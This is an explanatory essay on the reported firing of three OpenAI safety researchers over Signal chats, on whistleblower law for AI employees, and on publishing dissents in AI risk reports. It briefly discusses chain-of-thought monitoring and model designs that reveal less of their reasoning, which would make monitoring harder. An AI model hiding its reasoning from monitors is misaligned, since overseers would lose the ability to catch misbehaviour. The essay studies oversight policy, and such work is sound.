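Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring the chain of thought, the notes that many models write as they reason through a problem. Developers read these notes to catch misbehaviour. By summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to renounce designs that hide a model's reasoning. It resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he shared the draft with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

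On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, says that security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

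Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI gave contact with outsiders as the reason for firing them. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to METR was part of his job. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that investigation, and Korbak had talked to him on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice".

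Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, accusing her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the mailbox, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The researchers allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders.

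OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders also refer to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The leaders said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox itself.

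### What is and is not known

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules the researchers broke. Korbak says he received nothing in writing. The Journal reported that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The two reports may describe the same information or different information.

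OpenAI's silence fits both accounts. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that it might have legal and ethical reasons to withhold a good explanation. But an employer that had only a pretext for a dismissal would also prefer to say little. OpenAI had tolerated some dissent, since Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" while still working there. This is some evidence that criticism alone was not enough to get him dismissed, but OpenAI may still have objected to his dealings with METR.

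On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November.

In their open letter, the researchers urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for abandoning outside assessors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors, including METR, which partly addressed one of the researchers' concerns.

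Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI are also disputed. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026, Sayidali and colleagues write, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. This series of disputed cases gives staff a reason to be wary, but it does not show that OpenAI's explanation is false in any of them.

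### Why colleagues may keep quiet in either case

Staff decide whether to speak by judging what might happen to them, and they know little more about these dismissals than the public does. If they believe OpenAI punished its researchers for talking to METR, they will avoid METR. They may also avoid it if they believe the researchers broke a confidentiality rule but cannot tell which one, because they might break the same rule by accident.

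Even a small risk of dismissal can deter an employee from speaking frankly with an evaluator. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks a frank conversation raises the chance of dismissal by one percentage point. The conversation has an expected cost of $10,000 and no personal benefit. If confusion about the rules leads the employee to estimate the added risk at five points, the expected cost rises to $50,000. The true reason for the October dismissals affects this calculation only if the employee learns and believes it.

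So far, the evidence that staff have become more cautious comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in saying so. Korbak reports hearing from colleagues who are "afraid to talk to third parties now". Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. No published survey of OpenAI's staff confirms this. The embedded evaluators could help test it by recording how many employees decline to speak to them.

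In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this without discussing anyone's dismissal. Anthropic has given its staff a simpler rule, which is to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model design. Clear rules would also help OpenAI in any future dispute, because it could point to the rule an employee had broken.

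### What the law protects

Most private-sector employees in California work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Each whistleblower law forbids dismissal only for disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients.

| Rule | What an employee may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Breaches of the law | Government, law enforcement or people inside the company | In force |
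| California's SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Government or people inside the company | Pending in November 2026 |
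| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act | People inside the company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it should cover many of the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update them monthly on their reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to show that it could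 cause that much harm.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has a lower threshold for protection. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of open court. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors.

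In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass his own bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's existing whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would have put state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, under federal control. By December, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill passes, its final text will determine how much of SB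 53's whistleblower section survives.

Of these rules, only the EU's directive can protect an employee who goes public. It applies if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employee has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. It can also excuse someone who had to reveal a trade secret to report a breach. But the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken EU law, and interpreting a test too optimistically may not break any. The directive is also much less certain to help someone working in San Francisco than someone in a European office.

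None of these rules clearly protects an employee who gives evidence to METR or another private evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that no law he knows of protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. Nolan quotes him as adding that they probably shouldn't be protected. A blanket right to share company secrets with any outside safety group would be easy to abuse.

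The case for legal protection is stronger when employees speak to an evaluator that the company has already admitted and bound to secrecy. These employees now rely on the company's permission, which is set out in a contract they are not party to. If the company decides they exceeded that permission, the law gives them little help. They would be safer taking the same evidence to California's attorney general, whose staff may need an evaluator to explain it. Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to evaluators that meet set standards and already work inside the company.

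### Compared with a dissent in an intelligence estimate

In a National Intelligence Estimate, the right to dissent belongs to the participating agencies, not to individual analysts, and the head of each agency decides whether to use it. The two Army analysts who doubted the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons got no footnote because their centre did not record a dissent. An AI company's employee is in much the same position. The company has no equivalent of the Energy Department, a second institution with its own experts and budget that must take part in the finding and can refuse to sign it. Anthropic's stress-testing team has the expertise but is not independent, and METR, which is more independent, can take part only if invited.

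A dissenting agency's view also reaches the president in the same document as the finding. At an AI developer, an objection may reach executives but not the public, as happened with the warnings about OpenAI's monitoring. An objection may also be lost when the company combines employees' answers, as happened with the higher-risk answers of five Anthropic employees in the company's survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

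Intelligence officials can also lose their jobs, as the government's dismissals in 2025 showed. But a dissent is a normal part of their work, and signing one breaks no rule. AI developers have no comparable custom, so when an employee takes an objection to an outside expert, the company may treat the employee as either a dissenter or a leaker.

Employees of AI developers usually receive part of their pay in shares, and delaying a model can reduce the value of those shares. Intelligence analysts do not face this pressure, because their savings do not depend on whether readers like their estimates. Anthropic bars its outside evaluators from owning shares in the company because ownership could bias them. Shares could also bias the staff who write its findings, but a company could hardly recruit them without offering any. It could instead pay its testers more in cash, or let them keep their unvested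 shares if it dismissed them after a recorded dissent.

Leaking classified intelligence can be a crime, with harsher penalties than dismissal. But many people in government can lawfully read a classified dissent, including analysts at other agencies and the intelligence committees of Congress. An AI company decides who may see its trade secrets, and no outside body has a standing right to read them.

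This matters most for the subject the dismissed researchers cared about, which is whether people can still read a model's reasoning. That depends on the model's design, which is among the secrets companies guard most closely. So the employees who know the design are best placed to warn that a new model will be hard to monitor, but they would have to reveal a valuable secret to explain why.

### A dissent in a risk report

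A developer could adopt the dissenting footnote without copying the whole process for producing a National Intelligence Estimate. It would first have to decide who can dissent. Letting every employee do so might fill a report with objections from people who had not seen the evidence. The company could limit the right to those who ran the tests, analysed the results or reviewed the draft, and publish how many of them supported each objection. It could identify dissenters by role rather than name, as Kent's chiefs dissented under their titles, though this would do little to conceal someone's identity in a team of five.

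Executives would have to receive the dissent with the finding before deciding whether to release the model, and the public would later read both in the same report. A dissent in the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 could have pointed out the survey's missing answer and its overly broad lowest option, so that readers did not have to wait for METR's review in May.

Someone other than the report's authors would have to approve any redactions to a dissent, because the authors have an obvious reason to cut it. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already allows disputes to go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play a similar role. The same body could review any plan to dismiss a recent dissenter and require the company to give its reasons in writing. This would not protect employees who had leaked secrets, but it would give them and their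 colleagues an answer to the question OpenAI has left open since October.

Company lawyers would probably object to publishing dissents, because victims could use an employee's published warning in court if the model later caused the harm it described. Managers might then press staff to soften their dissents or keep them out of writing. Some employees might also exaggerate, since an alarming dissent would attract attention. Intelligence agencies can also dissent from poor motives, as the State Department did on Laos. Readers can judge a weak objection if they see its reasons beside the main argument.

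If a risk report contains no dissents, everyone with access to the evidence may have agreed, or nobody may have thought it safe to disagree. The company could help readers tell which by letting an outside evaluator survey its testers anonymously about whether they had felt free to object, and publish the answers.
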